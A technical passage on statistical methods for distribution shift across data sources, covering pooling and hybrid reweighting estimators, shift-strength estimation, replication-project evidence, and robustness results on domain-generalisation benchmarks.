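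The older James–Stein estimator also moves each source's average towards a common value, but by a fixed proportion of the distance. This reduces the total error over all sources, but the estimate for a source far from the others can have a much larger error than an estimate from its own data alone.

Let all but a fraction ε of the sources have means within h of some common value, while the rest may be anywhere. (Duan and Wang write δ for h, which is a maximum distance and not the shift strength.) With a noise variance of 1, the mean squared error over the sources is at most of order

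1/(Kn) + min(h², 1/n) + ε/n,

apart from logarithmic factors. For 100 sources of 100 records, a local estimate has an error of 0.01. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the formula gives:

- 0.0001 if all the sources have the same mean;
- 0.0010 if they are within 0.03 of a common value;
- 0.0015 if, in addition, 5% of them are arbitrary;
- about 0.01 if the sources may differ by 0.1 or more.

The method adapts to these cases without being given h or ε. Duan and Wang also prove that no method can improve on the formula by more than a constant factor, even if it is given both numbers. In the worst case, the best possible guarantee is about the same as that of the local predictor. Pooling improves the guarantee only if most of the sources are similar.

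The protection against bad sources is also weaker than it appears from the formula. With 100 sources of 100 records each, the theorem's λ is at least 2.2 standard deviations of a single record, so pooling could in principle move an estimate a long way. In practice the analyst would tune λ and probably use a smaller value.

The analyst also cannot tell from the data how much pooling has helped. Any estimate of h has an error of about 1/√n, which leaves an uncertainty of about 1/n in the squared error. That is as large as the whole squared error of a local estimate.

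## Telling systematic shifts from random ones, and treating each

Two hospitals can differ both systematically and randomly. One may specialise in older patients, while referral habits and local routines add many small random differences. Jin and Rothenhäusler therefore combine reweighting, which suits systematic differences, with pooling, which suits random ones.

### The hybrid shift model

The model produces the target from the source in two steps. A fixed reweighting first changes the distribution of some of the covariates, the set D. The random cell weights of the basic model then act on the result. In cell j, the density ratio of target to source is

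w_D(x_D) × W_j / W̄,

where x_D stands for a person's values of the covariates in D, w_D is an ordinary density ratio for those covariates, and W_j is the cell's random weight. If every W_j equals 1, this is covariate shift. If D is empty, it is a purely random shift.

Suppose 30% of the source hospital's patients are over 65 and the first step raises this share to 60%. Then w_D is 2 for older patients and about 0.57 for younger ones. The random step might raise the share further, to 62%, and also change how many patients smoke and how many have complications. The actual density ratio for older patients is then 0.62/0.3, or 2.07, but w_D is still 2. A standard density-ratio estimator would estimate the ratio of 2.07 and would also fit the random change in smoking. To avoid this, Jin and Rothenhäusler estimate the ratio from all covariates, regress its logarithm on the covariates in D, and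 use the fitted values as weights.

The systematic step covers only differences in recorded covariates. The model cannot represent a lasting difference in P(Y | X), because the systematic step leaves P(Y | X) unchanged and the random step that follows has no preferred direction.

### Augmented inverse hybrid weighting

The estimator for this model, augmented inverse hybrid weighting, uses source records with inputs and outcomes and target records with inputs only. It also needs the set D, the weights w_D, the shift strength δ² and two outcome models fitted to the source data. The model Q(X) predicts the outcome from all covariates, and Q_D(X_D) predicts it only from those in D. The analyst mixes their predictions:

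m(X) = λ Q(X) + (1 − λ) Q_D(X_D), with

λ = (w_D/n_s + δ²) / (w_D/n_s + δ² + 1/n_t).

The estimate of the target's mean outcome is then

source average of w_D × (Y − m(X)) + target average of m(X).

The pooling weight λ depends on x_D through w_D. With 1,000 source records, 200 target records and δ² = 0.004, λ is 0.55 for older patients and 0.48 for younger ones. For older patients, w_D is 2, so the source's information about them is only as precise as if it came from 500 records, and the estimator relies more on the target's records.

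Suppose that the outcome is a complication, that smoking is the only covariate outside D, and that the target's sample contains more smokers in both age groups than the source:

| Age group | Share of target sample | Predicted from age | Average prediction from age and smoking | Mixed prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 65 | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.322 |
| 65 or younger | 0.4 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.110 |

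If the weighted source residuals average zero, the estimated complication rate is 0.6 × 0.322 + 0.4 × 0.110, or 0.237. The unadjusted source rate is 0.16. Adjusting for age alone gives 0.22, and adjusting fully for both covariates gives 0.252. The hybrid estimate of 0.237 therefore includes the whole age adjustment but only about half of the smoking adjustment, because 200 patients give a noisy estimate of how many of the hospital's patients smoke.

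The estimator approaches a simpler method in three cases:

- If w_D is close to 1 for everyone, λ is nearly constant. The method is then approximately augmented inverse distance weighting, which pools the predictions for the two samples.
- If δ² is much larger than the sampling terms, λ is close to 1. The estimator still reweights only on D but takes the full model's predictions for the target's patients.
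- If the target sample is very small, 1/n_t dominates and λ is close to 0. The estimator then ignores differences in the covariates outside D.

The method also gives a confidence interval, based on the variance

Var[w_D (Y − m)]/n_s + Var[m]/n_t + δ² Var[Y − m].

The first variance is over the source, and the other two are over the intermediate population that the systematic step produces. More records reduce only the first two terms. In the example, Var[Y − m] is about 0.16, so the third term alone gives a standard error of 2.5 percentage points. The formula for λ minimises the total among functions m whose errors average zero in the source at each value of x_D. That restriction also keeps small errors in w_D from having a first-order effect on the estimate.

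The theory treats D as known and fixed in advance. It requires w_D to lie between positive limits, so the source must contain every kind of patient in the target, as defined by the covariates in D. The outcome models must come from data independent of the random perturbation, and the product of the errors in w_D and m must shrink faster than 1/√n_s. The numbers of records and cells must also grow in proportion. In practice λ depends on an estimate of δ² from the target's covariates, which the theorem does not cover.

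The method estimates a mean outcome, or a treatment effect if the analyst applies it separately to treated and untreated people. Jin and Rothenhäusler leave extending it to trained predictors to future work.

### Quantile plots

A normal quantile plot can indicate which kind of shift is present. The version that Zhang and Rothenhäusler use has four steps:

1. Choose many functions of a record, such as the individual covariates. If the target has outcomes, include the outcome too.
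2. Apply a linear transformation, estimated from the source, that makes the functions uncorrelated and gives each a variance of 1. Statisticians call this whitening.
3. For each transformed function, subtract the target average from the source average and divide by √(1/n_s + 1/n_t).
4. Sort the results and plot them against the values expected from a standard normal distribution.

If the populations do not differ, the points lie near a line with slope 1. Under a random shift they still lie near a straight line, but its slope is

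√(1 + δ²/(1/n_s + 1/n_t)).

With the two hospitals' sample sizes and δ² = 0.004, the slope is 1.29. With 10,000 records from each hospital, it would be 4.6, so the same shift would be much easier to see. If most points follow a line but a few lie far from it, those few probably reflect a systematic shift.

Zhang and Rothenhäusler's plots for the stores' sales data were roughly straight and steeper than the unit line. In the health surveys with blood lead levels, the points for 2001 and 2005 lay close to the unit line, while those for 1999 and 2017 formed a pronounced S-curve. Zhang and Rothenhäusler suggest that random changes may have combined with another kind of shift in those two years. The plots for Medicare payments also curved at the ends, although random perturbations seemed to explain part of the difference between states.

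An outlier on the plot may not identify the covariate that shifted, because whitening usually mixes several covariates. Whitening is unnecessary if the functions are already almost uncorrelated. In the gene-expression data, about 90% of the correlations between test functions lay between −0.06 and 0.06, so Jeong and Rothenhäusler skipped whitening.

A straight line doesn't prove that a shift is random either. Two hospitals that have always differed in dozens of ways, some upwards and some downwards, could produce a single plot that looks just as straight. Plots for later years would help, because lasting differences would put the same functions at the same ends of the line each time.

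### Estimating the shift strength

The same comparisons give an estimate of δ². For each test function, let v_s and v_t be its variances in the source and target. Jin and Rothenhäusler look for the value of δ² that solves

average of [gap² / (v_s/n_s + (1/n_t + δ²) v_t)] = 1,

where the average is over the test functions. The left side falls as δ² rises, so a computer can find the solution by repeatedly halving an interval. If the left side is already 1 or less at δ² = 0, the estimate is zero.

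For whitened functions, Zhang and Rothenhäusler have a direct formula. If z is a gap divided by √(1/n_s + 1/n_t), then

δ² = (1/n_s + 1/n_t) × (average of z² − 1),

or zero if this is negative. For the two hospitals, δ² = 0.004 corresponds to an average z² of 1.67. With 50 uncorrelated functions, this estimate has a standard error of about 0.002, half its own size. With 1,000 functions the standard error would be less than 0.0005.

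Jin and Rothenhäusler get more functions by adding r², sin r and cos r for each standardised covariate r. Correlations between these functions do not bias the average, but they make the estimate less precise than it would be with the same number of uncorrelated functions.

A systematic shift can badly distort the estimate of δ². Suppose 19 of 20 uncorrelated test functions have an average z² of 1.67, and the last, age, differs by half a standard deviation. Age alone raises the average z² to 3.67 and the estimate to 0.016, four times the correct value. The analyst should therefore first regress each test function on the covariates in D and use only the residuals.

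### Choosing the covariates to reweight

Sometimes the analyst knows D from how the data arose. For example, if investigators recruited only patients over 65, age belongs in D. Otherwise, the analyst can look for covariates whose gaps are too large to be explained by a random shift.

Jin and Rothenhäusler try two rules. The threshold rule flags a covariate if its gap, in standard deviations, exceeds

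1.96 × √(1/n_s + 1/n_t + δ²),

at the usual 5% level. For the two hospitals this threshold is about 0.20. If the age difference had inflated δ² to 0.016, the threshold would be 0.29, and a systematic gap of 0.25 in another covariate would go unnoticed. The other rule divides each gap by its sampling error alone, fits a mixture of two normal distributions to the results, and flags the covariates in the more extreme group.

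To check a chosen D, the analyst predicts each remaining covariate from those in D and compares the residuals' weighted average in the source with their average in the target. The difference should be approximately normal, with a standard error that includes δ². With 20 remaining covariates, the test flags differences larger than about 3.0 standard errors, rather than 1.96, to account for the multiple comparisons. The analyst can add the most extreme covariate to D and repeat the test until it flags nothing. Jin and Rothenhäusler call this a heuristic because the theorem does not cover a D chosen from the same data.

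If the threshold rule flags no covariates, the implementation still puts the three with the largest gaps into D. Including a covariate unnecessarily adds fairly little error. Suppose the outcome changes by b for each standard deviation of a covariate. If the covariate's shift is purely random, reweighting on it contributes 0.005b² to the expected squared error between the two hospitals, and pooling contributes 0.0025b². If it also has a systematic gap of half a standard deviation, pooling contributes 0.065b², while reweighting still contributes 0.005b². The two contributions are equal when the systematic gap is 0.1 standard deviations, which is no larger than a typical random gap here. Putting a covariate into D is therefore safer when in doubt, as long as there are few such covariates and the source has enough overlap with the target.

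### Simulations and three multi-site data sets

Jin and Rothenhäusler simulated purely random shifts with 1,000 records from each population, ten covariates and shift strengths from 0 to 0.004. Other simulations added a fixed change in the means of three covariates and used up to 50 covariates. Replacing the estimated λ with its ideal value did not visibly reduce the error, and the intervals had satisfactory coverage. Choosing D from the data worked about as well as knowing it.

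In the simplest simulation, the outcome is one covariate plus noise with the same variance. The variance formulas imply that pooling's typical error there is about 14% lower than that of exact covariate balancing when there is no shift, but only 2% lower at δ² = 0.004. At that level, the random shift in the unexplained part of the outcome causes most of the error in both methods.

In the tests on real data, each site in turn served as the source for every other site. The methods used the target's covariates to estimate its treatment effect or mean outcome, and the researchers compared the result with the estimate from the target's full data. Two of the methods were for covariate shift. Augmented inverse probability weighting reweights on all covariates and adds an outcome model, while stable balancing uses the most even weights that match the covariate averages.

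The first data set came from the Pipeline project, in which 25 laboratories repeated experiments on ten hypotheses about moral judgement. The project's leader invited laboratories where the original findings should in theory recur, so there was little reason to expect systematic differences. Both methods for covariate shift had large errors and low coverage. Pooling reduced the typical error by up to 40% for one hypothesis, compared with augmented inverse probability weighting. The hybrid method did about as well as pooling, and both had intervals with high coverage. This reduction in error is more than one would expect from pooling alone, and Jin and Rothenhäusler suggest that unstable weights may also have made the weighting method less accurate.

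Krefeld-Schwalb and colleagues collected the second data set to study how effects vary, so they chose groups of participants that were likely to differ. The tests used 13 groups and four hypotheses. The hybrid method usually had the smallest error, especially when the mixture rule chose D, and its coverage was close to 95% for every target group. Stable balancing also had nearly correct coverage but larger errors, while the intervals from augmented inverse probability weighting often missed the target.

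Pooling without reweighting was almost as accurate as the hybrid method, even though these groups were chosen to be different, so the data give only modest support for the extra step. After the correction for D, the remaining covariate gaps looked approximately normal in quantile plots for five pairs of groups. Part of this improvement is automatic, because the mixture rule had already picked out the covariates with the most extreme gaps.

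The third test used census data to estimate the share of people in each American state who earn more than $50,000. Both new methods had smaller errors than the older ones, and the gains were largest for Missouri, North Carolina and Tennessee. The hybrid method was slightly better than pooling for most states. The intervals of both new methods sometimes covered the true share less often than they should, but still more often than the older methods' intervals did.

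### Conditional shifts that leave the covariates unchanged

Intervals can be too narrow if outcomes shift more than covariates do. In the extreme case, only the relation between them changes. *Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators* (2026) describes a test with synthetic data in which each record receives an outcome generated for another record's covariates. Both distributions stay the same, but the relation between covariates and outcomes is gone. As with sites A and C, no check of the covariates would reveal the change, and neither would adding the overall outcome rate to a quantile plot.

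The paper proposes a statistic that is zero if, among people with the same inputs, the outcome does not help predict which population a person comes from. The statistic measures conditional shift separately from covariate shift, but it requires outcomes from both populations. Without outcomes from the target, no check can rule out conditional shift, for the same reason that no method could tell a target rate of 0.2 from one of 0.8.

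An analyst with several labelled sources can at least compare them with one another. If outcomes have shifted about as much as covariates in every comparison, it is more plausible that they will do so in the next target, but that target may be an exception.

The only direct test is to collect some outcomes from the target. Suppose the rates at site A are known exactly and the target is site C, where the employment rate for people with X = 0 is 0.3 instead of 0.2. Outcomes from about 200 people chosen at random at site C give an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the 5% level. Checking only the predictor's average error over everyone would require about 1,000, because the errors for X = 0 and X = 1 partly cancel. The test should therefore compare predictions with outcomes within each group.

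*Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) develops such tests for groups the analyst has not specified in advance. For covariate shift and conditional shift separately, it first tests whether any sufficiently large subgroup had a large change in performance, then whether a shift in a few particular variables would account for the change in all subgroups. A set of variables remains a possible explanation unless the test rejects it, so with a small labelled sample many wrong explanations may remain.

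A difference within a group may still be random. If both rates were known exactly, a gap as large as the one between A and C would be very unlikely as a random shift at δ² = 0.002. But with only 200 target outcomes, sampling adds an error of about 0.03, which makes the gap about 2.5 combined standard errors. That is unusual but possible. With more outcomes from site C, we could measure the gap more precisely, but we still wouldn't know whether it recurs elsewhere.

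## What shifts between real data sources look like

To learn how real shifts behave, an analyst needs many sites that have recorded the same outcomes, so that any of them can serve as a target whose outcomes are already known. Replication projects work well for this because their laboratories all run the same experiment, so the variables mean the same thing at every site. The sites differ mainly in who takes part, along with small departures from the protocol.

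### 680 repetitions of the same experiments

Jin and colleagues used two such projects from the social sciences, the Pipeline project and Many Labs 1. The Pipeline project studied moral judgement in 29 populations. In Many Labs 1, 36 sites repeated well-known experiments, such as one on whether people choose differently when the same options are described as gains or as losses. Pipeline invited laboratories that expected the original findings to recur, while Many Labs accepted volunteers whatever they expected. Together, the projects supplied 680 studies of 25 hypotheses at 65 sites.

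For each hypothesis, the researchers paired every site, as the source, with every other site, as the target. Each method had to predict the effect measured at the target site, using all the source's data but only covariates from the target, such as age, gender, education, income and political ideology. Since the true effects are unknown, the researchers judged each method by whether its 95% prediction intervals contained the target's estimate for about 95% of the pairs.

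Suppose a source site and a target site each have 400 participants, half of them treated, and the outcome has a variance of 1. Each site's estimate of the treatment effect then has a variance of 0.01. If the source's estimate is 0.40 and the two populations do not differ, the interval for the target's estimate is 0.40 ± 1.96 × √0.02, or 0.12 to 0.68.

In both projects, intervals of this kind contained the target's estimate less than 95% of the time, so sites that try to copy one another still differ by more than sampling error.

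Adjusting for the covariates with entropy balancing or a doubly robust estimator, which combines reweighting with an outcome model, did not solve the problem. Both methods underestimated the uncertainty that remained after the adjustment, so their intervals had coverage below 95%, and sometimes below that of intervals that ignored shifts altogether. The adjusted estimates were not necessarily closer to the target's than the unadjusted ones.

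Jin and colleagues also discuss an earlier study of another multi-site data set, in which covariate adjustment gave estimates that were unbiased on average across sites. The two results are compatible. If reweighting leaves an error of +0.2 at half the sites and −0.2 at the other half, the average error is zero, but an interval that allows only for sampling error may still miss most of the targets.

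### Splitting up a predictor's loss

Other studies have also found that covariates explain little of the difference between sites. Jin and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Lu, Ben-Michael and colleagues, which found that changes in the covariates accounted for less than 10% of the discrepancies between sites in welfare-to-work experiments.

For predictors, Cai and colleagues developed a method that divides a change in loss between the two kinds of shift. Let P be the source, Q the target, and R_P(x) and R_Q(x) the predictor's expected loss in each population for people with inputs x. The method compares the two losses over a shared distribution of inputs, S, whose density is proportional to

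p(x) q(x) / (p(x) + q(x)),

where p and q are the input densities of the source and the target. S therefore gives most weight to inputs that are common in both. The change in loss is the sum of three terms:

- E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P], the effect of moving from the source's inputs to the shared ones;
- E_S[R_Q − R_P], the effect of the conditional shift;
- E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q], the effect of moving from the shared inputs to the target's.

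Suppose the target has the inputs of site B, where 60% of people have X = 1, and the employment rates of site C, which are 0.3 and 0.4. For the employment predictor that uses site A's rates of 0.2 and 0.5, the expected squared loss rises from 0.187 to 0.238. In the shared distribution, 44% of people have X = 1, and the three terms are 0.0126, 0.0336 and 0.0048. The second term, conditional shift, accounts for about two thirds of the rise.

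All of the 0.0336 comes from people with X = 0. The employment rate has changed just as much for people with X = 1, but their expected loss is 0.25 in both populations. Their outcomes vary less at a rate of 0.4 than at 0.5, and this offsets the predictor's error. Because the decomposition measures the change in one predictor's loss, it can miss a conditional shift that would affect a different predictor or a treatment decision.

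Cai and colleagues tested the method on census data in which they knew the cause of each shift. The method correctly identified a conditional shift between West Virginia and Maryland. In another test, they trained an employment model only on people aged up to 25. Its accuracy in the general population was 66%, and the method attributed most of the loss to inputs that the training data lacked. New training data from all ages raised accuracy to 73%. In a milder version, the training data included all ages but over-represented young people. Accuracy was 69%, the method attributed more of the loss to the first term, and reweighting the existing data raised accuracy to 80%.

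These experiments are good evidence that the method can identify the kind of shift and suggest a remedy. Because the researchers constructed the shifts, the experiments don't show which kind is more common.

Larger collections of tabular data (data in rows and columns) provide evidence on natural shifts. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) examines 7,650 source-target population pairs in three census tasks: predicting income, mobility and public insurance coverage. It describes conditional shift as common in tabular data because important variables are often missing, and notes that the source data may reveal little about the target. The income gap between California and Puerto Rico fits this description.

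### The same shift on two scales

Jin and colleagues nevertheless found that conditional shift was often weaker than covariate shift in the replication data. The disagreement is largely about units.

They began with a decomposition much like the one for loss, but applied it to the treatment effect. Let φ be a quantity whose average is the effect. If half of the participants receive the treatment, φ is 2Y for a treated person and −2Y for an untreated one. Let φ_P(x) be its average in the source among people with covariates x. The gap between the two sites' effects is then

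(E_Q[φ_P(X)] − E_P[φ_P(X)]) + E_Q[φ − φ_P(X)].

The first part is the gap that adjusting for covariates would remove, and the second is due to conditional shift. Their sizes depend both on how much the populations differ and on how well the covariates predict φ, although conditional shift often looks larger in a direct comparison.

Consider a simpler case in which the quantity of interest is the average outcome, with variance 1, and a random shift typically moves every standardised average by 0.05. The gap then divides as follows:

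| Outcome variance that the covariates explain | Typical gap due to the covariates | Typical gap due to the rest | Covariates' share of the mean squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.011 | 0.049 | 5% |
| 20% | 0.022 | 0.045 | 20% |
| 50% | 0.035 | 0.035 | 50% |

The two shifts are equally strong in every row, because each gap is 0.05 times the standard deviation of the part of the outcome it concerns. But in the first row, an analyst who asked how much of the gap the covariates explain would conclude that conditional shift dominates.

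The welfare-to-work finding may have the same explanation. If the recorded covariates account for less than a tenth of the variation in how people respond to a programme, they will also account for less than a tenth of the squared gaps between sites under a random shift. But the finding is also consistent with programmes that differed from place to place, so it does not show whether the shifts were random.

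The unscaled measure indicates how much error reweighting could remove, which matters when deciding whether to reweight. The standardised measure helps to estimate how large the remaining error is likely to be.

Jin and colleagues therefore measured conditional shift as

E_Q[φ − φ_P(X)] / sd_P(φ − φ_P(X)),

where sd_P is the standard deviation in the source. Treating covariate shift in the same way would mean dividing by the standard deviation of φ_P(X), which is close to zero when the covariates predict the effect poorly. To avoid this instability, they used the covariates' own averages instead:

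√[(1/L) Σ_ℓ (E_Q[X_ℓ] − E_P[X_ℓ])² / Var_P(X_ℓ)],

for L uncorrelated covariates. If two covariates differ by 0.3 and 0.1 standard deviations, for example, the measure is √0.05, or about 0.22. When the researchers tried measures that lacked the scaling or the stabilisation, either the covariates no longer predicted the conditional shift or the resulting intervals were much wider.

On these standardised measures, covariate shift exceeded conditional shift for most pairs of sites. Both shifts tended to be larger between an American site and a foreign one than between two American sites. Where conditional shift was stronger, covariate shift tended to be stronger too, so visible covariate shift can help predict hidden conditional shift.

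The random-shift model offers an explanation, but part of that explanation applies only to experiments. With an average outcome near zero and a variance of 1, φ has a standard deviation of about 2, mostly because its sign changes with treatment assignment. Every site assigns treatment by the same random procedure, so this source of variation cannot shift. Suppose individual treatment effects have a standard deviation of 0.5 and the covariates do not predict them. A random shift that moves covariate averages by 0.05 standard deviations then typically moves the average effect by 0.025, or 0.0125 standard deviations of φ. Conditional shift therefore looks a quarter as strong as covariate shift, although the same random process caused both.

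A predictor of the outcome itself has no such fixed component. Under the model, the two standardised shifts are equally strong for a hospital's complication rate or a canton's employment rate. The replication results therefore support using covariates to gauge the size of a hidden shift, but they don't justify assuming that the hidden shift in a prediction problem is the weaker one.

### Intervals based on the visible shift

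Jin and colleagues used the relationship to build a prediction interval around the covariate-adjusted effect, assuming that the standardised conditional shift is no larger than the covariate shift. In the example with 400 participants per site, suppose the adjusted effect is still 0.40, the covariate shift is 0.25, and the unexplained part of φ has a standard deviation of 2. The interval is then 0.40 ± 0.25 × 2, or −0.10 to 0.90, compared with 0.12 to 0.68 if there were no shift.

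The worst-case method allows any target within a certain KL divergence of the reweighted source. The researchers set this limit to the 99th percentile of the estimated divergences between sites. A real analyst could not calculate that percentile without outcomes from the targets, so the comparison gave the worst-case method an unrealistic advantage.

A third approach applies when the sites have already tested other hypotheses together. The analyst calculates the ratio of conditional to covariate shift in those earlier tests and uses the middle 95% of the ratios as the limits for the new hypothesis. Ideally, the analyst would use the true ratios for the new hypothesis.

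The results were:

| Assumption about the target | Performance of the 95% intervals |
|---|---|
| No shift | Coverage too low |
| Covariate shift only | Coverage too low, sometimes lower than with no adjustment |
| Conditional shift no stronger than covariate shift | At least 95% coverage for most hypotheses, with much narrower intervals than the worst-case method |
| Ratio of the shifts similar to that for earlier hypotheses | Coverage close to 95%, with intervals almost as narrow as the ideal ones |
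| Worst case within a set distance | At least 95% coverage, but with very wide intervals |

The simple bound holds more often than the theory requires. If the two shifts were equally strong and the analyst had many covariates, the ratio would approximately follow a standard normal distribution, and the bound would hold for only about 68% of pairs. For the bound to hold for 95% of pairs, the ratio needs a standard deviation of about 0.5. Conditional shift must therefore have been about half as strong as covariate shift in many of these experiments. A limit of twice the covariate shift would be safer for predicting outcomes instead of treatment effects.

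Jin and colleagues also propose a less optimistic limit for experiments, equal to 0.75 times the usual normal quantile. At the 95% level, this allows a conditional shift up to about 1.5 times the covariate shift.

### Random or systematic?

Within each hypothesis, the ratios had a smooth, roughly normal distribution. Jin and colleagues take this as a sign that the shifts were random rather than adversarial. Such a distribution is hard to reconcile with a few very large conditional shifts between sources whose covariates are nearly identical.

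The centred distribution is weaker evidence against lasting differences between sites, because each pair of sites appears twice, once in each direction. If participants at one site always respond more strongly, its effect is too high as a prediction for the other sites, and their effects are too low as predictions for it. These positive and negative gaps roughly balance, so the distribution would look centred anyway. A better test would be whether a site's gaps have the same sign for many unrelated hypotheses.

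The paper limits its interpretation to settings like these projects, where experimenters try to be consistent and the differences are unintended. In one counterexample, one site deliberately recruits university students while a second recruits only middle-aged people. In another, researchers change the experimental materials between sites. The variables and effects may then no longer mean the same thing at each site, and comparing the two shifts may make little sense.

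Deliberate recruitment can make the bound too loose or too tight. If researchers choose populations that differ in age and education, covariate shift grows more than conditional shift, and the intervals become wider than necessary. If they instead recruit the same mix of ages, genders and incomes everywhere, covariate shift is close to zero and the intervals can be far too narrow. Jin and colleagues say this case may call for a worst-case analysis.

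They tested the first possibility on data from Krefeld-Schwalb and colleagues, who had chosen their 13 groups of participants to be diverse. Covariate shift again exceeded conditional shift for most pairs, by a wider margin than in the replication projects. Intervals based on the simple bound had valid coverage and were narrower than the worst-case intervals, but much wider than the ideal ones. Learning the ratio from some groups made the intervals for the others considerably narrower.

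### Pooled training on benchmarks

In benchmarks for domain generalisation, a model trains on several sources, called domains, and then makes predictions for a new one. *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think* (Li, Hong and colleagues, 2023) cites four studies from 2021 and 2022 in which most specialised methods did little better than ordinary training on the pooled data. Methods that did better under one type of shift often did poorly under another.

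Cai and colleagues used their decomposition to examine one such failure. The task was to classify land use in satellite images, with training images from before 2013 and target images from 2016 or later. A method called DANN learns features that look alike in the source and the target. It reduced the loss due to shifts in the features but increased the loss due to changes in the relation between features and land use, and overall it did no better than ordinary training.

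Reddy and colleagues suggest a reason why pooled training is hard to beat. When hidden variables shift, a predictor may have to use relationships that are specific to each source, and covariates that do not cause the outcome can still carry information about the hidden variables. Ordinary training keeps this information, which an invariance method discards.

Another reason may be the choice of data. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* points out that human labels for images are largely consistent across sources, so image benchmarks contain mostly covariate shift, the setting where pooling has its strongest guarantees. Good results on those benchmarks are weak evidence about performance on tables of hospital or employment records, where the outcome for people with the same inputs can differ between sources.

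Most benchmarks also fix how strong each shift is. Li and colleagues varied the strength by adding random noise to images of handwritten digits. They trained models on two sources, one with clean images and one with slight noise, using ordinary pooled training and more than 20 other methods. From 20 models per method, they took the three that did best at a noise level of 0.32, on a scale where pixel values range from 0 to 1. The average accuracies in percent included:

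| Network and training method | Noise 0.32 | Noise 0.40 | Noise 0.48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, pooled training | 77.8 | 47.7 | 26.5 |
| Small network, Mixup | 93.2 | 84.1 | 69.2 |
| Small network, group DRO | 74.0 | 50.3 | 29.9 |
| ResNet-50, pooled training | 97.4 | 84.0 | 54.8 |
| ResNet-50, Mixup | 85.4 | 49.2 | 26.6 |
| ResNet-50, group DRO | 82.4 | 53.1 | 30.5 |

Mixup trains on blends of images from different sources. It was far more accurate than pooled training with the small network but far less accurate with ResNet-50, a much larger network. Group DRO offered little protection because both of its sources were much less noisy than the targets.

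The noise does not change which digit an image shows, so this is pure covariate shift. Pooled training still failed at the higher noise levels. Li and colleagues examined which parts of the images the networks used and found that the pooled network relied on small local details, which predict the digit well in clean images but disappear under heavy noise. Adding more training sources reduced the problem but did not remove it.

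ResNet-50 with pooled training would have looked almost perfect on a benchmark whose only noise level was 0.32. Because the noise was artificial, we can't infer from the experiment how often real sources shift this much. But it does show that a pooled predictor's success at one strength of shift is a poor guide to its performance under a slightly stronger shift.

### Sources that make predictions worse

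Adding a data source sometimes does a lot of harm, which would rarely happen if real shifts were always weak and independent. Jain and Bansak cite Shen, Raji and Chen (2024), who found that combining data from many diverse sources can reduce a model's performance. They called this the "Data Addition Dilemma" and proposed rules of thumb for choosing which sources to add. The income predictions also became worse as records from Puerto Rico entered the training data.

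More varied training data does not always help with covariate shift. Li and colleagues found that training on strongly shifted images sometimes made a model robust to every milder shift, but in other tasks it had little effect or even worsened performance under milder shifts. Large-scale pretraining did not guarantee robustness either. CLIP, which was pretrained on a huge collection of images and text, adapted well to many new tasks, but a mild shift of a kind that was rare in its pretraining data could reduce its accuracy more than it did for models trained from scratch. Further training on that kind of shift made CLIP considerably more robust.

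How to choose sources depends on which shift does the harm. Shen and colleagues' approach, as Jain and Bansak describe it, compares the joint distributions of inputs and outcomes. Jain and Bansak compare only what the pooled predictor leaves unexplained, so a hospital with much older patients can still be a useful source if age affects their outcomes in the same way. They select sources instead of weighting them because they found that many leading algorithms performed worse on real data with reweighting. They tested only some algorithms, including one that balances the sources, so their finding does not rule out weights based on an estimate of each source's shift strength.
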